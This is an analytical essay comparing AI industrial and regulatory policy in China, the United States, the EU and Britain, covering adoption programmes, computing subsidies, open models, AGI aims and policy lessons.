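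Britain has no general AI law. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, the government promised "growth zones" with easier planning and power connections for data centres, more AI in public services, and a twentyfold increase in public computing power for research by 2030. It also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests other countries' frontier models. Britain is therefore closer to the United States on regulation and to the EU on public computing.

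| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the goal** | Party and State Council for adoption; founders for most company work on AGI | White House for national leadership in AI; companies for AGI | Commission, Parliament and member states |
| **Who pays** | Companies, state funds, banks and local governments | Mostly companies | EU and national budgets, with private investors for gigafactories |
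| **AGI in official policy** | "Explore" paths to it; state institutes work on it | A Pentagon committee studies it | Mentioned as a reason for larger computing centres |
| **How government promotes adoption** | National targets, local plans, vouchers and state-owned firms | Deregulation, federal and military use, and training | Sector strategy, regional hubs and a 2030 target |
| **Open or closed models** | Supports open models, but has drafted export licences for the largest | Encourages open models, though leading companies keep their best ones closed | Lighter duties for many open models |
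| **Role of regulation** | Registration of public services and rules for particular uses | Voluntary accord, early access to models and opposition to state laws | One general law, applied in stages |

### Rules for models and rules for buildings

American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes Chinese and American regulation as near opposites. China regulates algorithms closely but organises and subsidises data centres, power lines and robots. The United States hesitates to regulate models, but permits, environmental reviews and grid-connection queues can delay a data centre for up to a decade. Nobody in the United States has the authority to coordinate computing, networks and electricity, as Beijing does through its nationwide computing network.

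China and the United States have each moved towards the other's approach, though the contrast between them is still useful. In June 2026 Trump signed a cybersecurity order requesting a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). American states have also passed AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a task force to challenge such laws in court and a plan to withhold some broadband money from states that keep them.

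Chinese regulation can also help companies. Angela Zhang of the University of Southern California writes in the DigiChina collection that driverless cars can't move from the laboratory to the road until the law allows it. Chinese officials set aside trial zones, then worked out rules on liability and insurance. American companies had started testing years earlier, but by March 2026 robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities had permitted commercial services in only six.

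### Similar aims or different ideas?

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute argues in the DigiChina collection that the Five-Year Plan and the American AI Action Plan are strikingly similar. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open-source models despite the safety risks. The White House wants "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and Chinese planners write of storming fortified positions.

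Chorzempa sees the role of the state as the main difference between the American and Chinese approaches. The White House wants to remove barriers to AI, while Chinese planners want the state to help create what AI needs, including domestic chips, a national computing network and a national market for data.

Hao Chen of the Harvard Kennedy School and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School argue that the United States and China have different ideas of what AI is for, according to the HBS AI Institute's summary, *The AI Race Goes Global*. In their account, the United States, with its service economy, private capital and fixation on AGI, treats AI mainly as a way to amplify mental work. China treats it as an input into production, most valuable in the industries where the country is already large.

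Their main example is UBTECH, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoid robots. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in it and brought it into the supply chains of local carmakers. The company's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Chorzempa compares two government plans, while Chen and Rithmire compare whole economies, including what investors and companies want. The White House can favour adoption while the American industry focuses on AGI. Chorzempa's claim is easier to check, but it is less informative, because almost any government would say that it wants to develop AI and spread its use.

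Chen and Rithmire may also mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference in ideas. China's huge manufacturing sector would create many uses for AI in factories even if the country's leaders thought about AI exactly as Americans do. Chinese use is also less industrial than they suggest, since much of it happens in offices, according to CAICT's figures.

American Affairs offers a third interpretation, that Beijing has not settled on one idea of AI. On this view, the central government lets people who see AI as a general-purpose technology work alongside people who expect AGI, whichever route they favour. This interpretation fits the policy texts better than the idea of a single Chinese vision, and it would explain why Chinese planners can mention AGI without organising policy around it.

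### "America chases AGI, China applies AI"

The US government has also been adopting AI quickly. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In September Trump opened America.gov, where people can ask about government services in plain language. The site runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

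Federal policy also covers schools and exports. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025) describes a task force on AI education and training for teachers. A July 2025 order created a programme to promote American AI abroad.

The slogan also describes companies poorly. DeepSeek and Zhipu want AGI as openly as OpenAI does, and American cloud companies sell AI for everyday office work. The two industries differ far more in resources than in goals, since the American companies have many more good chips.

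The Chinese and US governments both promote AI use, but China's pushes adoption harder and with far more policy instruments. The United States has no counterpart to AI Plus, no national uptake target and no federal scheme that subsidises computing for start-ups across the country. Chinese local governments typically pay 30% to 60% of the cost of rented computing, according to American Affairs. The best-funded attempts to build AGI, however, are American and private.

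### "Private America, state-run China"

This contrast is more accurate, because the Chinese state owns telecoms companies and banks that pay for AI, and it can decide which chips a company buys. But RAND found that private firms have driven most of China's growth in AI. The state provided only about 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first funding round. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that China passed a law in April 2025 promising private businesses stronger protection of their rights, although it was then too early to judge its effect.

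Chen and Rithmire cite the register of generative AI services as evidence of the state's large role. By early 2026 it contained 1,177 services, nearly a quarter of them from state-linked organisations, which suggests that about three quarters came from organisations without a known link to the state. A count of services is a rough measure, since it counts a city's parking-permit chatbot the same as ByteDance's Doubao.

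The American government is also involved in the AI industry. It decides where Nvidia may sell its best chips, buys AI for the armed forces, and in August 2025 agreed to take a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which is more than the whole of China's national AI fund.

The clearest remaining difference is that American companies have more freedom than Chinese ones to refuse what their government asks. The accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an American company could decline to sign it and keep selling its models. A Chinese company cannot offer a chatbot to the public without going through the regulator. American companies can also turn to courts and state governments when they disagree with Washington, while Chinese companies have little recourse against Beijing.

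### Lessons for Western governments

CSET's advice to spend public money on several routes to AGI makes most sense for slow research, because private investors have little reason to pay for a method that may take 15 years to work. Critics can reply that large language models have not stalled, and that officials may be worse than investors at choosing between scientific theories. The White House also already calls for research into new paradigms of AI in its Action Plan, so the disagreement is partly about how much to spend. These objections count less against grants for a range of small teams than against a huge national programme, because the government would lose little money if most of the teams failed.

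An essay in American Affairs argues that the United States should combine its focus on AI capability with China's focus on putting AI to use, because even a superintelligence would make nobody richer if it sat idle in a data centre. It gives the hypothetical example of New York and San Francisco issuing compute vouchers while Washington sets deadlines for companies to adopt AI, but concedes that Americans might find this tyrannical or counterproductive.

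The practical objections are stronger. When Congress paid for regional innovation programmes under the CHIPS and Science Act, it spread the money thinly to satisfy many constituencies. China has a related problem, and in July 2025 Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Computing vouchers suit a country where computing is scarce. But if factories hold back from using AI because their data is poor and their production lines all differ, as Chinese researchers report, cheaper computing will not help them much. Training workers and testing AI in real workplaces would probably help more, and neither requires national targets.

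The United States might also learn from China's data policy. In 2026 the US-China commission suggested that Congress consider a national strategy that treats data as an economic asset, according to Qazinform's *How China's data strategy could reshape the AI race*. China has treated data this way since 2020. It has set up data exchanges in several cities and lets companies record data as an asset in their accounts. But the quality of the data is uneven, and some private companies are reluctant to trade on state-led markets. American companies might be just as reluctant to share their factory records with competitors.

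Brookings recommends grants and subsidised computing for American open models. Chinese open models have become popular even in the United States, where Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. American officials mostly agree in principle with supporting open models. The White House's AI plan described their "geostrategic value," although FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted that the plan did not specifically encourage federal agencies to use them. The main objection to open models is safety, because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Beijing is now weighing similar concerns in its draft export rules.

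Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want the United States to cooperate more with China on AI's risks, because they think China is not racing to AGI. Their argument is strongest if the main danger comes from companies that cut corners to stay ahead. Clayton would answer that falling behind is dangerous whatever China intends, an argument that is strongest if a small lead in AI can grow into a large one. In 2026 the Trump administration acted on both views, agreeing to a channel with China for AI incidents while trying to cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia chips abroad.
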